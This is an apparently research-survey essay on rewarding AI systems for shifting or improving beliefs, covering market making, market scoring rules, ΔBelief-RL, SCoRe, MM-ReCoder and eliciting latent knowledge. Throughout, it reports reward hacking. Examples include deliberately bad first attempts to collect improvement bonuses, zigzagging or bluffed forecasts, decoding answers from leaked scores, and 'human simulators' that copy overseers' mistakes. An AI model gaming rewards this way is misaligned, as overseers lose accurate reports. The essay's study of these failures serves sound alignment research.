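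In the intended equilibrium, the predictor's estimate already reflects every argument the adversary could make. In the example with ten test results, the predictor's estimate is 80% from the start. Showing it the six passes doesn't change the estimate, which accounts for the person hearing about the four failures too. The developer then deploys the predictor and discards the adversary.

### Would training reach that equilibrium?

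A commenter on *AI safety via market making* objects with an example about coins. Suppose 1,000 coins have landed, 700 of them heads. The predictor and the adversary can see them all, but the person can look at only one coin per round, for ten rounds, and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. If seven of the ten coins are heads, the person will estimate that there are 7 + 990/2 = 502 heads in total. The predictor has to predict the person's answer, so it should say about 502 even though it can see 700 heads.

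The commenter also points out that the adversary gets no reward once the predictions are stable. If it shows coins at random, the predictor can't foresee which ones the person will see, and each coin moves the prediction by about 0.4 on average. The adversary therefore does better by staying unpredictable, and the predictions never become stable.

Hubinger replies that an adversary that considers how its habits shape the predictor isn't myopic in the required sense. A myopic adversary should choose the best argument against the current predictor. The commenter asks how a developer would train such an adversary, and Hubinger admits that a myopic training procedure avoids rewarding the wrong behaviour but doesn't rule it out. Even a perfectly myopic adversary is indifferent between arguments when none of them moves the prediction, so its reward doesn't keep it at the equilibrium.

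Another worry is that some questions take people longer to settle than any question in training. A second exchange under the post compares this with asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If every training question settled within ten rounds, a predictor that learned to estimate opinions after ten rounds would do just as well in training as one that learned to estimate settled opinions. The two would differ on questions that take longer, which are where an overseer most needs help. Hubinger says that how a trained network would behave on those questions depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows.

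A settled opinion may still be false. Hubinger acknowledges that some false arguments might convince people more than any true ones do, even after people have heard every reply. One commenter imagines an opening argument that persuades the person to stop reading, which would earn the adversary a large reward and leave no chance of correction. Hubinger's main defence is cross-examination. Each argument comes with a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it, and in the next round the adversary can question that copy or inspect its internal workings. Exposing a lie moves the prediction a long way, so it earns a large reward. This helps against arguments that the adversary knows to be false, but not against convincing honest mistakes.

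### Market making between language models

*From Competition to Coordination* tested a simplified version of the scheme with sixteen models from the GPT, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. In each trial, one copy of a model acted as the market maker and another as the trader. The market maker gave a judgement, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. The trader then wrote an argument meant to shift that number as far as possible, and the market maker answered again. This continued until the market maker had given ten judgements, or until its last three numbers were within 0.2 of one another.

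The experimenters compared the accuracy of the market maker's last judgement with that of its first. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | GPT | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
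| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark and fell in the other 22. Qwen 8B improved by 11 to 18 points on every benchmark, while both of OpenAI's open-weight models got worse on four of the five. The Llama family's gain on TruthfulQA came mostly from its largest model, which improved by 17 points. Without that model, the family's average gain would have been about 1 point.

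These results are encouraging about exchanging arguments, but they provide little evidence about rewards. The experimenters instructed the models rather than training them, so no adversary could learn that splitting or deception earns reward. The market maker judged the question itself, whereas Hubinger's predictor estimates what a person will come to think. The main comparison was with a single first answer, so some of the gain may have come from giving the model up to nine more attempts. The experiments also compared market making with debate, and market making was up to 8% more accurate. The stopping rule was also loose, since a market maker that went from 0.45 to 0.55 to 0.65 would count as having settled even though it had just changed its answer.

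The paper reports that medium-sized models gained the most, and suggests that the largest ones had less room to improve or were too confident in their first answers. Those models are now well behind current systems, so the gains may not carry over.

### Paying for movement or for accuracy

If the overseer will eventually learn the answer, it can use Hanson's market scoring rule instead of paying for movement. Suppose one AI takes the overseer's estimate straight from 0.5 to 0.9, and another takes it from 0.5 to 0.8, down to 0.4 and then up to 0.9. With the logarithmic score, the payments are:

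| Move | Payment for movement | Market scoring rule, event happens | Market scoring rule, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.69 | 1.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.81 | −1.79 |
| Total for the three moves | 1.2 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 directly | 0.4 | 0.59 | −1.61 |

Payment for movement gives the second AI three times as much. The market scoring rule gives both the same, because the intermediate estimates cancel.

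The market scoring rule also distinguishes evidence from noise. In the earlier market, 40% of traders know the answer and the rest guess, so a single order moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3. An overseer who updates the same way and pays for movement gives the AI 0.2 for every opinion, including its guesses. A market scoring rule based on the Brier score would give the AI 0.16 when it knows the answer and charge it 0.04 on average when it guesses. Grace's proposal avoids paying for guesses by requiring evidence that the buyer can check, but an overseer who changes their mind because an AI sounds sure doesn't have that protection.

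An overseer without an outcome might try to stop the zigzags by paying only for the distance between its first estimate and its last. But this would remove the reason for honesty. With six passes and four failures, the AI would earn 0.48 by showing only the passes and 0.30 by showing everything, so it would hide the failures. In Grace's scheme, the AI reveals unwelcome evidence because each reversal earns another payment. The overseer can't stop paying for reversals without losing that benefit. (A later, better-informed judgement could stand in for the missing outcome, although the AI might then try to influence that judgement.)

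### When another agent reports in between

The payments under a market scoring rule cancel only if the same AI makes every move. Suppose Alice reports first, Bob second and Alice again at the end. Her total payment is

[S(her first report) − S(starting estimate)] + [S(her last report) − S(Bob's report)]

Bob's report doesn't cancel. The worse it is, the more Alice earns by correcting it, and her first report can influence it.

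How much this matters depends on how their evidence fits together. Suppose a patch works only if the server runs the library version it needs. Alice knows which version the patch needs, and Bob knows which version the server runs. Each is independently version 1 with probability 51% and version 2 with probability 49%. Alice alone can say only that the chance of a match is 51% or 49%, depending on which version the patch needs, but anyone who knew both versions would know for certain whether they match.

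If Alice honestly reports 51%, she reveals that the patch needs version 1. Bob can then move the estimate to 0% or 100% and collect almost the entire payment. If she leaves the estimate at 50%, Bob has only his own evidence to go on. He has one turn, so he does best to report honestly, and his 51% or 49% reveals the server's version. Alice then collects the payment. She could also bluff by reporting 49% when she believes 51%. If Bob trusts her, he becomes certain of the wrong answer, and she earns even more by correcting him.

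The table gives Alice's expected total under the Brier score. The last column uses the earlier example in which Alice's signal is right 60% of the time, Bob's is right 70% of the time, and the two are independent given the outcome.

| Alice's first report | The versions must match | Independent noisy signals |
|---|---|---|
| Her honest belief | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| The starting estimate, unchanged | 0.25 | 0.007 |
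| A bluff that Bob believes | 1.00 | −0.001 |

Alice should report honestly straight away with the noisy signals, but wait or bluff with the library versions. Bob won't keep believing her if she bluffs, though, and once he ignores her first report, she can do no better than wait.

Alice's last report is always honest because she has no later reward to protect, so an overseer that can wait for it gets the right answer. But if the overseer has to decide right after Bob's report, and Alice is waiting until her last report to share what she knows, it will have an estimate of only 51% or 49% for a question the two agents could have settled together.

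Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, explain the difference between the two columns. They measure the value of a piece of evidence by how much it improves the best achievable expected score. Two pieces are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. Alice's noisy signal is worth 0.010 by itself and 0.007 after Bob's, so the signals are substitutes. Her knowledge of the library version is worth 0.0001 by itself and 0.25 after Bob's, so the two are complements. In Chen and Waggoner's weather examples, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because rain is most likely when the two are close together.

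They prove that if the traders' signals are substitutes in a strict and strong sense, traders in every equilibrium rush to reveal what they know. If the signals are complements in the same sense, traders in every equilibrium delay for as long as possible. The "strong" condition is needed because a trader can reveal only part of a signal or deliberately blur it, so the value of these partial disclosures must fall or rise in the same way. The converses also hold. For example, if the signals aren't strong substitutes, the traders can arrive in an order for which no equilibrium reveals the information immediately.

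Chen and Waggoner give a largely negative answer to whether an overseer can choose a scoring rule that turns any evidence into substitutes, and they find that no interesting signals are substitutes for every decision. A market scoring rule therefore can't guarantee prompt reports by itself. The overseer would also have to know whether its AIs' pieces of evidence are substitutes, which it often won't know before hearing them.

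But an overseer who trains the AIs can, unlike a market, credit each report with only that report's payment, so that Alice's first report gains nothing from her later correction of Bob. This is Hubinger's requirement of myopia again, and it is again hard to make sure that training has produced it. The overseer can instead let each AI report only once, but it then loses whatever Alice could have added after hearing Bob. Shrinking the reward for later predictions, as Ban suggests, also makes waiting less attractive, but with the library versions the reward would have to shrink by a factor of more than 2,000 before honest reporting earned more than waiting.

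### Paying for better decisions

A change of mind isn't always worth paying for. Suppose an overseer gains 10 by releasing a working patch and loses 20 by releasing a broken one. It should release the patch only if the chance that it works is above two thirds. A report that raises the overseer's estimate of that chance from 50% to 90% makes releasing the patch worthwhile, with an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A report that raises it from 10% to 50% changes the estimate by the same amount but doesn't change the decision, because the overseer wouldn't release the patch in either case. An overseer who pays for the size of the change would pay 0.4 for each report, while one who pays for better decisions would pay up to 7 for the first and nothing for the second.

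Economists have long recognised that a buyer of information can't tell what a report is worth without reading it, and has no need to pay after reading it. An AI buyer can get around this by having a copy of itself read the report, decide whether the price is fair, and keep nothing if it declines.

A report can still mislead the copy. In a recursive information market, the copy can use the same procedure to buy information about the report before it decides, and then information about that information. Suppose it is considering the report that raises its estimate to 90%, and another AI offers a note showing that the tests ran on the wrong version of the library. The note brings the estimate back to 50%, so the report is worth nothing. Without the note, the overseer would have released the patch at an expected loss of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5, on top of the price of the report. The AI that found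 the flaw can therefore charge for the note. This lets a competitor profit by supplying what the first seller left out, whereas Grace's scheme relies on one expert to supply both sides of the case.

Recursion also lets a person check an answer that is too long to check directly. The discussion of *AI safety via market making* uses the example of summing a list of numbers when the person can add only two at a time. A commenter points out that the adversary would need about as many arguments as there are numbers to establish the total, whereas debate would need far fewer, because the debaters examine only the part of the sum they disagree about. Hubinger replies that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. For a list of eight numbers, it would cite the predictor's total for each half, and the person would add the two totals. If the predictor is right about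 single numbers, the person can correct it on pairs, then on lists of four, and so on.

This works because half a list is clearly a smaller problem than the whole list. Many questions an overseer cares about don't break down so neatly, and their answers can then support each other in a circle. The commenter's example is a predictor that justifies 2 + 5 = 8 by 8 − 5 = 2, and 8 − 5 = 2 by 2 + 5 = 8. A recursive market could go wrong in the same way if a report and the note supporting it both relied on the same false claim. For debate, another commenter suggests deducting from a side's score each time it asks the judge to look further into a claim. A debater who kept asking without reaching anything the judge could check would lose.

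## The case for rewarding an AI as its own beliefs improve

An overseer that rewards an AI for changing the overseer's opinion can end up rewarding it for moving that opinion back and forth. During training, though, the overseer often knows the right answer, so it can instead reward each step that raises the probability the AI itself assigns to that answer.

Rewarding an AI as its beliefs improve helps to show which steps were useful. Suppose an AI playing 20 Questions earns a reward only for naming the secret word. If it loses, a question that ruled out half the dictionary earns the same zero reward as a question that ruled out nothing.

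### Why the gains add up to a final score

Let b₀ be the probability that the AI gives the right answer at the start, and bₜ the probability after step t. The reward for each step is the gain in the logarithm:

reward for step t = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

Over T steps, each belief between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is

log b_T − log b₀

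The total reward is the AI's final logarithmic score minus its initial one, because the intermediate scores cancel. For the same reason, a lone trader's payment under Hanson's market scoring rule depends only on the starting and final forecasts. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for reductions in uncertainty.

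The result holds only if the overseer counts falls in full and gives every step the same weight. If each step counted 10% less than the one before, an AI that went from 0.5 to 0.8 and back to 0.5 would earn 0.47 − 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.047 for ending where it began.

The third condition is that the AI can't influence its starting belief. Suppose the overseer rewards an AI for the improvement in Brier score between two forecasts, and the AI believes throughout that a shipment has a 60% chance of arriving on time. It gets no reward if it says 60% twice, but if it says 0% first and 60% afterwards, its expected reward is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36.

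The overseer also has to track the right quantity. Hu and colleagues point out that rewarding an AI for reducing its uncertainty can reward it for becoming confidently wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an AI goes from 50% to 95% confidence in the wrong one. Its entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, falls by 0.49, so it would earn a reward. A reward based on the logarithm of its probability for the right answer would instead penalize the change, because that logarithm falls by 2.30. Hu and colleagues therefore train on the probability of the right answer, which they estimate by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing.

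If the total is just the final score minus a constant, splitting it up helps through how training assigns credit. Crediting each step only with its own gain can undervalue steps that prepare for later ones. In the earlier example of the library versions, learning the first version is worth almost nothing until the AI learns the second, so the AI would have almost no reason to ask about the first. The alternative is to credit each step with later gains too, but then the AI has a reason to plan for those gains, and the three conditions matter much more.

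### ΔBelief and the game of 20 Questions

Auzina and colleagues call their method ΔBelief-RL. After each question and answer, the training program adds "Is the secret" to the record of the game and measures the probability that the model continues with the secret word. The model doesn't report this probability itself, so it can't misstate it in the ordinary way.

The probability of the next word might be a poor measure of what a model has learned, so Auzina and colleagues checked it in two ways. They had Qwen3 models read games played by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The measured probabilities rose as the games went on, and rose more in games that ended in success. They also had models propose eight questions each turn and ask the one that raised the probability most, which won more games. (This only works as a test, since choosing the question requires knowing the secret word.)

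In training, the reward for a turn is

outcome + 0.1 × max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0) − penalties

Every turn receives an outcome reward of 2 if the model eventually names the word and 0 if it doesn't. The penalties are 0.05 per turn, 1 for repeating a question and 5 for an invalid question.

Auzina and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate successful games by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They then applied reinforcement learning on 1,000 secret words, with a larger Qwen3 model answering the questions. The models played 16 games per word, and the algorithm compared each turn's reward with the rewards at the same turn of the other games. On new words, the success rates were:

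| Model | After imitation only | Trained on outcomes | Trained with ΔBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

The last two columns differ in more than the belief reward. The outcome-trained models received the same credit for every turn of a game, so some of the gain may come from assigning credit turn by turn.

The larger ΔBelief model also beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which has far more parameters and won 14.4% of games. But a player wins if its question mentions the secret word, and the trained models learned to list examples in their questions. One won by asking about three kinds of apple at once, including the secret word, "honeycrisp". DeepSeek hadn't trained on the game, so it had no chance to learn this trick.

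The method seems to teach something more general. In a game of guessing a person's home city, where the experimenters rejected questions that named several cities, the larger ΔBelief model's win rate was 12.6 percentage points higher than the outcome-trained model's. It also led by 11.1 points at diagnosing customers' problems, where it could ask only one question at a time.

### When only rises count

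The max in the formula means that a fall in belief costs nothing. The total reward therefore depends on the path:

| Probability of the right answer | All changes counted | Only rises counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.94 |

Auzina and colleagues count only rises because, when they counted falls too, some were so large that they swamped the outcome reward and made training unstable. Hu and colleagues instead regard the negative reward from a fall as a useful penalty for fetching a document that confuses the model.

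To earn extra reward by zigzagging, a model would have to learn to lower its own probability of the right answer and then restore it. This may be possible even if every answer it hears is true, because the training program measures the model's belief from a record that includes the model's own questions. A question about an unrelated topic might lower the probability of the secret word, and returning to the original topic might raise it again.

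The main obstacle is that the algorithm gives each turn credit only for that turn's belief change. A question that lowers the probability earns a belief reward of zero and gets no credit for the rise that follows. Other games will usually contain better questions at the same turn, so training should make such a question less likely.

The penalties alone would be a weaker defence. In the table's last row, the extra rise earns 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047, less than the 0.10 penalty for the two extra turns. But a detour would earn more than the penalty if the probability fell by more than a factor of about 2.7 and then recovered. The log changes that Auzina and colleagues observed ranged from about −22 to 24. Recovering from a log fall of 20 would earn 2, as much as winning the game. An AI that maximised its total reward could therefore gain from zigzags, unless they made it lose the game.

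The ΔBelief models asked fewer questions per game and repeated themselves less as training went on, whereas zigzagging would have had the opposite effect. Training did collapse when the belief reward had a weight of 0.5 or more, but zigzagging may not have been the cause.

Even with turn-by-turn credit, a reward that ignores falls in probability can also favour unreliable evidence within a single turn. Suppose an AI gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and can ask one of two questions. The first will rule out half of the alternatives, raising the probability to 0.67, a gain of 0.29 in log probability. The second gets a reply that is right 80% of the time, so the probability rises to 0.8 in four cases out of five and falls to 0.2 in the fifth. Its average gain is 0.19 if falls count and 0.38 if they don't. The overseer should prefer the first question, but a reward that ignores falls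 favours the second. This matters little when nearly every reply is true, as in 20 Questions, but it could matter a lot for an AI that searches the web.

### Whose belief to measure

ΔBelief measures belief with the model it is training, so the measure changes during training. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) instead measures gains with a frozen copy of the model. Its agent answers questions from HotpotQA by choosing which passages to read. The agent's reward for each passage is the change in the log probability that the frozen copy gives to the correct answer.

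Dou gives three reasons for freezing the copy. First, if the model being trained did the measuring, the reward for the same passage would drift as the model changed. Second, the training algorithm already uses a frozen copy to keep the model from moving too far from its starting point. Third, a frozen copy gives stable, reproducible measurements.

Freezing also helps with the condition about the starting belief. The frozen copy's initial probability for each question stays the same whatever the AI learns, so the AI can't increase its possible gains by starting out less sure. Dou counts falls as well as rises, with a cap so wide that it rarely matters.

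The drawback of using a frozen copy is that the reward no longer tracks what the AI itself believes. The AI can earn a reward for reading a passage that is new to the frozen copy, even if the AI learned the same information long ago. Auzina and colleagues argue that a question's usefulness depends on what the particular agent already knows, which is a reason to measure with the current model. They tried a lagged copy, and training went worse than with their clipped reward. But that version also left large falls unclipped, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the lag itself.

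Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter model and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with the correct ones. The untrained model scored 0.25. Training on outcomes alone raised this to 0.43 after 50 steps, but by step 150 every output broke the required format and the score was zero. With the information-gain reward, the score reached 0.52 after 200 steps. The share of answers that matched exactly peaked at 24% halfway through, then fell to 15%.

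These results support rewarding intermediate steps more than they support freezing the reference model. The algorithm learns from differences within a group of attempts, and each of Dou's groups contained only two. When both attempts broke the format, they got the same penalty, so the model had nothing to learn from. Rewarding individual passages preserved some differences between the attempts.

### Scoring a belief against the evidence

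All of these rewards compare the AI's belief with the truth, so an AI that fails to update can still score well by luck. Suppose a red cylinder is equally likely to be under any of four cups. An AI lifts cups 1 and 3 and doesn't find it, so the probability that it is under cup 4 rises to 50%. If the AI still says 25%, its Brier loss is 0.56 when the cylinder is under cup 4 and 0.06 when it is under cup 2. An AI that updated to 50% has a loss of 0.25 either way, so the AI that ignored the evidence gets the better score in half of these games.

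An overseer that can calculate the posterior can score the AI's belief against it. The squared difference between 25% and 50% is 0.0625 in every game. This is the (q − p)² term from the earlier algebra for the Brier loss, without the noise from the outcome. This score directly penalises a belief that the AI could have updated with the evidence it had.

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, tested a version of this idea. Their agents write a line listing the answers that they think are still possible, then either gather more evidence or commit to an answer. A simulator calculates the exact posterior. For four possible turns in the cups task, the scores are:

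| Written belief | Action | Score for the belief | Score for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup 2 or 4 | Lift cup 2 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Any cup | Lift cup 2 | −2.64 | 0.00 |
| Cup 2 or 4 | Answer "cup 4" | −0.07 | −7.42 |
| Cup 4 | Answer "cup 4" | −9.92 | −7.42 |

The AI in the second row loses 2.57 points for failing to use what it saw. The AI in the last row has claimed more than it knows, and it gets the same low score even if the cylinder is under cup 4. The belief score depends mainly on whether the written belief, if correct, would lead to a sensible next action. The action score compares the AI's action with what a teacher who knows the posterior would do.

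The main method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), uses only the action score and never reads the written belief. Adding the belief score did not raise accuracy. In a comparison on one model with 4 billion parameters, the success rates were:

| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Action score only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
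| Action and belief scores | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| Belief score only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

The belief score improved this model's beliefs. On HiddenGames, its written line named exactly the remaining possibilities on 57% of turns with the belief score and 39% without it. But the model also became too ready to trust a line that named a single answer. When the line named one answer but the evidence still allowed several, the model committed to that answer on 95% of turns with the belief score and 44% without it.

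The untrained models' main problem was that they didn't act on their beliefs. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several possible answers, they committed to one answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. After RLVB with the action score, they did so 0.1% to 2.2% of the time. Across three models and three benchmarks, RLVB raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points over the untrained models, almost entirely because the models gathered more evidence before answering.

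The two scores correspond to different meanings of "could have updated". The belief score penalises an AI for neglecting evidence it already has, and the action score penalises it for answering when it could have gathered more. In these tasks, answering too early did more damage than neglecting evidence. An overseer that wants to use the AI's probabilities in its own decisions may still care more about neglected evidence.

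A simulator can calculate an exact posterior only if it has a list of every possible hidden answer, the starting probability of each, and what each would lead the agent to observe. Sin and colleagues could provide this for HiddenGames, which includes Minesweeper and the cups task, and for Pro-Worlds, a set of visual puzzles that the agent explores through a small window. They couldn't provide it for RoboQuest, where a robot searches simulated kitchens, so they used RoboQuest only for testing. The large gains there suggest that training on tasks with a known posterior can improve performance on tasks without one. Nobody can list all the ways a shipment might be late, so an overseer who cares about such questions would have to rely on this kind of transfer.

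*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses another task with an exact posterior. An agent asks questions about a secret number, and the reward for each question is mainly the fraction of the remaining candidates that it eliminates. Unlike gains in log probability, these fractions add up to a total that depends on the path. Going from 100 candidates to 50 and then to 25 gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while going straight to 25 gives 0.75. An agent that maximised the total would therefore tend to prefer several modest questions to one excellent one. *ECHO* avoids most of this problem by comparing each question only with questions asked at the same turn in other games.

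### When the AI can choose where it starts

Researchers have also used rewards for improvement to train models to correct their own answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at mathematics problems. Before the second attempt, they told the model that its solution might contain an error, but not whether it did. Without further training, the model got 52.6% right on the first attempt and only 41.4% on the second.

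Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt improved both attempts, but it didn't teach the model to correct mistakes, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. Kumar and colleagues explain that a model can do equally well in training by learning to fix its first answer or by learning to give its best answer at once and repeat it. Only the first approach lets it correct mistakes on new problems.

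Their method, SCoRe, adds a bonus for improvement. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong. The second attempt earns

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

with α = 10. Fixing a wrong answer earns 11, repeating a right one earns 1, and spoiling a right one costs 10.

This looks like an invitation to fail the first attempt on purpose. Whether it is depends on how much of the second attempt's reward training also credits to the first. Call that share γ. The first attempt's total credit is then

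r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂

Failing the first attempt on purpose increases the total reward whenever γα is greater than 1, if it doesn't affect the second attempt. With α = 10 and full credit, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11, while two right answers earn 2. Deliberate failure would often raise the total even if it made the second attempt harder. A model that normally gets 60% of first attempts right would gain by failing them all unless this cut its second-attempt accuracy by more than 49 percentage points.

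SCoRe sets γ to zero, so the first attempt earns only r₁ and the model gains no reward by spoiling it, however large the bonus. Before introducing the bonus, SCoRe also trains the second attempt while penalising changes to the first. This teaches the model to treat the two attempts differently and keeps the first from deteriorating.

After SCoRe, the model got 60.0% right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second, a gain of 4.4 points. The gain was 2.6 points without the bonus and 2.2 without the preliminary stage. So the bonus helped, but the model could learn some self-correction without it.

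In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model without SCoRe's safeguards to write code that reproduces a chart, look at the result and revise the code. The reward applied to both attempts together, so the first attempt shared the credit for any improvement. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Reward | First attempt | Second attempt | Second attempt repeats the first |
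|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 46.9% |
| Final score plus a bonus for improving | 66.7 | 84.3 | 0.3% |
| The same, plus half the first score | 85.0 | 85.5 | 55.6% |
| Shared first attempt, then final score only | 83.7 | 86.0 | 21.6% |

With the bonus, the model learned to write extremely poor code first and then fix it. It improved 87.5% of its charts, but its final charts were hardly better than without the bonus. The bonus was only 0.1 on a scale where a perfect chart scored 1, but that was enough to encourage this behavior because a bad first attempt carried no penalty. Once the first attempt's score counted for half, a bad first attempt lowered the reward by more than the bonus raised it. The model stopped writing poor code first, but it went back to repeating itself.

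The approach in the last row, which has no bonus for improvement, worked best. In its first stage, the model makes one attempt at a chart and then eight separate revisions. This stage trains only the revisions, by comparing them with one another. All eight start from the same attempt, so subtracting its score would not change the comparison. A second stage trains both attempts on the final score, so the model gains no reward by starting badly.

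An overseer could train an AI to revise its forecasts in the same way. The overseer would record one early forecast, show the AI new evidence, sample several revised forecasts and compare their scores. The AI would then learn which revisions were better, and it couldn't gain by making the early forecast worse.

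## Agents that learn from their scores or influence what they are scored against

Rewards for improvement fail if the AI can manipulate its own starting point. All four answers depend on the broader assumption that the score arrives after the AI has finished and that the AI can't change what the score is based on.

An AI can violate this assumption in three ways. A score seen partway through a task may reveal the answer. Over many tasks, the AI may learn what the overseer tends to believe and predict those beliefs instead of what is true. Its report may also change the event it describes, or the later judgement of whether the report was right.

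### Scores that give away the answer

Suppose an AI says there is a 60% chance that a shipment has arrived, and the overseer shows it the Brier loss before asking for a final forecast. A loss of 0.16 means the shipment arrived, and a loss of 0.36 means it didn't. The AI can then report 100% or 0% and get a perfect final score.

With more than two possible answers, the AI may have to adjust its report to be able to learn the right answer from its score. The quadratic score that Oesterheld and colleagues use for several outcomes is twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. The AI knows what it stated, so it can work out from the score which outcome occurred, as long as it gave no two outcomes the same probability. An AI that thinks four answers are equally likely could report 23.5%, 24.5%, 25.5% and 26.5%. This lowers its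 expected score by only 0.0005 and lets it work out the right answer.

Showing only an average loss doesn't solve the problem if the AI can submit more than once. On ten yes-or-no questions, it could report 50% on nine, for a loss of 0.25 each whatever the answers are, and a 60% chance of yes on the tenth. An average loss of 0.241 then means the tenth answer is yes, and 0.261 means it is no.

Leaks through the score do the most damage when the overseer scores the final belief, because the AI chooses that belief after seeing the leak. They also weaken rewards for improvement, since an AI that goes from 25% to 100% by decoding its score gets the same reward as one that found the answer by investigating. They matter less when the overseer rewards the AI for changing the overseer's mind, because an overseer who can calculate the score already knows the answer. A frozen forecast is safe unless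 the AI has already seen a score on a related question, such as one about another parcel in the same van.

The remedy is to withhold every score until the AI has made its last report. A training program can still calculate a score for each step, as long as the AI doesn't see it during the task.

### Predicting the overseer instead of the world

Withholding scores during a task doesn't stop an AI from learning across tasks, because training changes the AI in response to its scores. If outcomes determine the scores, the overseer mostly wants this learning. But overseers often can't observe the outcome, so they score the AI using their own judgement.

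Suppose an AI thinks a software patch has a 30% chance of working, but has learned that the overseer approves 80% of patches that look like this one. If the overseer uses its own verdict as the outcome when computing the Brier score, the AI expects a loss of 0.41 for saying 30% and 0.16 for saying 80%. The scoring rule is still proper, but it now rewards an honest forecast of the overseer's verdict instead of whether the patch works.

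Random mistakes by the overseer do much less harm than predictable ones. If the overseer's verdict is wrong at random 10% of the time, an AI that thinks a patch is 60% likely to be sound scores best by reporting 58%, and the overseer can correct for the difference. If the overseer always misses the same kind of bug, the AI can learn to report that patches with that bug are sound.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes what could go wrong even when the overseer makes no mistakes in training. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the cameras will show. Its developers also want it to say whether the diamond is really there, since a thief might have tampered with a camera. They train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened.

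Two kinds of AI would do well in this training. A "direct translator" answers from its own understanding of what happened in the vault. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. If people make no mistakes in the training cases, the two give the same answers and have the same loss. Otherwise, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistakes. If a thief fools the cameras after training, the human simulator would give the same wrong answer as a person watching the video.

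### Is it impossible to train for honesty?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this worry into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a fact latent if the developers can't observe it. They call an AI honest if it gives the answer that is most probable under its own model of the world, and robustly capable if it does as well as possible under every change in its circumstances. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer that the evaluator thinks is true.

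Developers can't base a reward directly on something they can't observe, so they have to use an evaluator's best guess. The first theorem covers an evaluator that makes learnable mistakes in training, meaning that on some question, the AI's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. The AI gets more reward on that question by giving the answer it expects from the evaluator, so every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator.

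The main theorem covers an evaluator that is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, so an AI that pursues either one gets full reward. If the training method doesn't favor some robustly capable AIs over others, it may therefore produce one that tries to match the evaluator.

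Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that labels code as correct or incorrect. Suppose a human engineer correctly labels 1,000 snippets. An honest AI and a simulator would both score 1,000. If another snippet had a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest AI would label it incorrect, while the simulator would label it correct.

How much this proves depends largely on the assumption that the training method is indifferent, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce either AI. Given this assumption, it follows almost immediately that the developers can't be certain which one they will get. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the simulator is. Real training methods do favour some solutions, such as those that are easier to learn, and this could make honesty more or less likely.

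Developers could also try to discourage simulators. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding AIs whose answers vary more, on the theory that a simulator's answers would vary too little. But a simulator could vary its answers by picking at random among the situations consistent with what a person would see. This counterexample shows that the remedy can fail, but it doesn't rule out other remedies.

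The first theorem doesn't depend on indifference, but it describes an AI that has learned to maximise its reward perfectly. If the engineer makes a predictable mistake on 10 of the 1,000 snippets, an honest AI scores 990 and a simulator scores 1,000. Real training might stop at 990 if honesty is easier to learn. It might also produce an AI that memorises the ten exceptions and answers honestly elsewhere.

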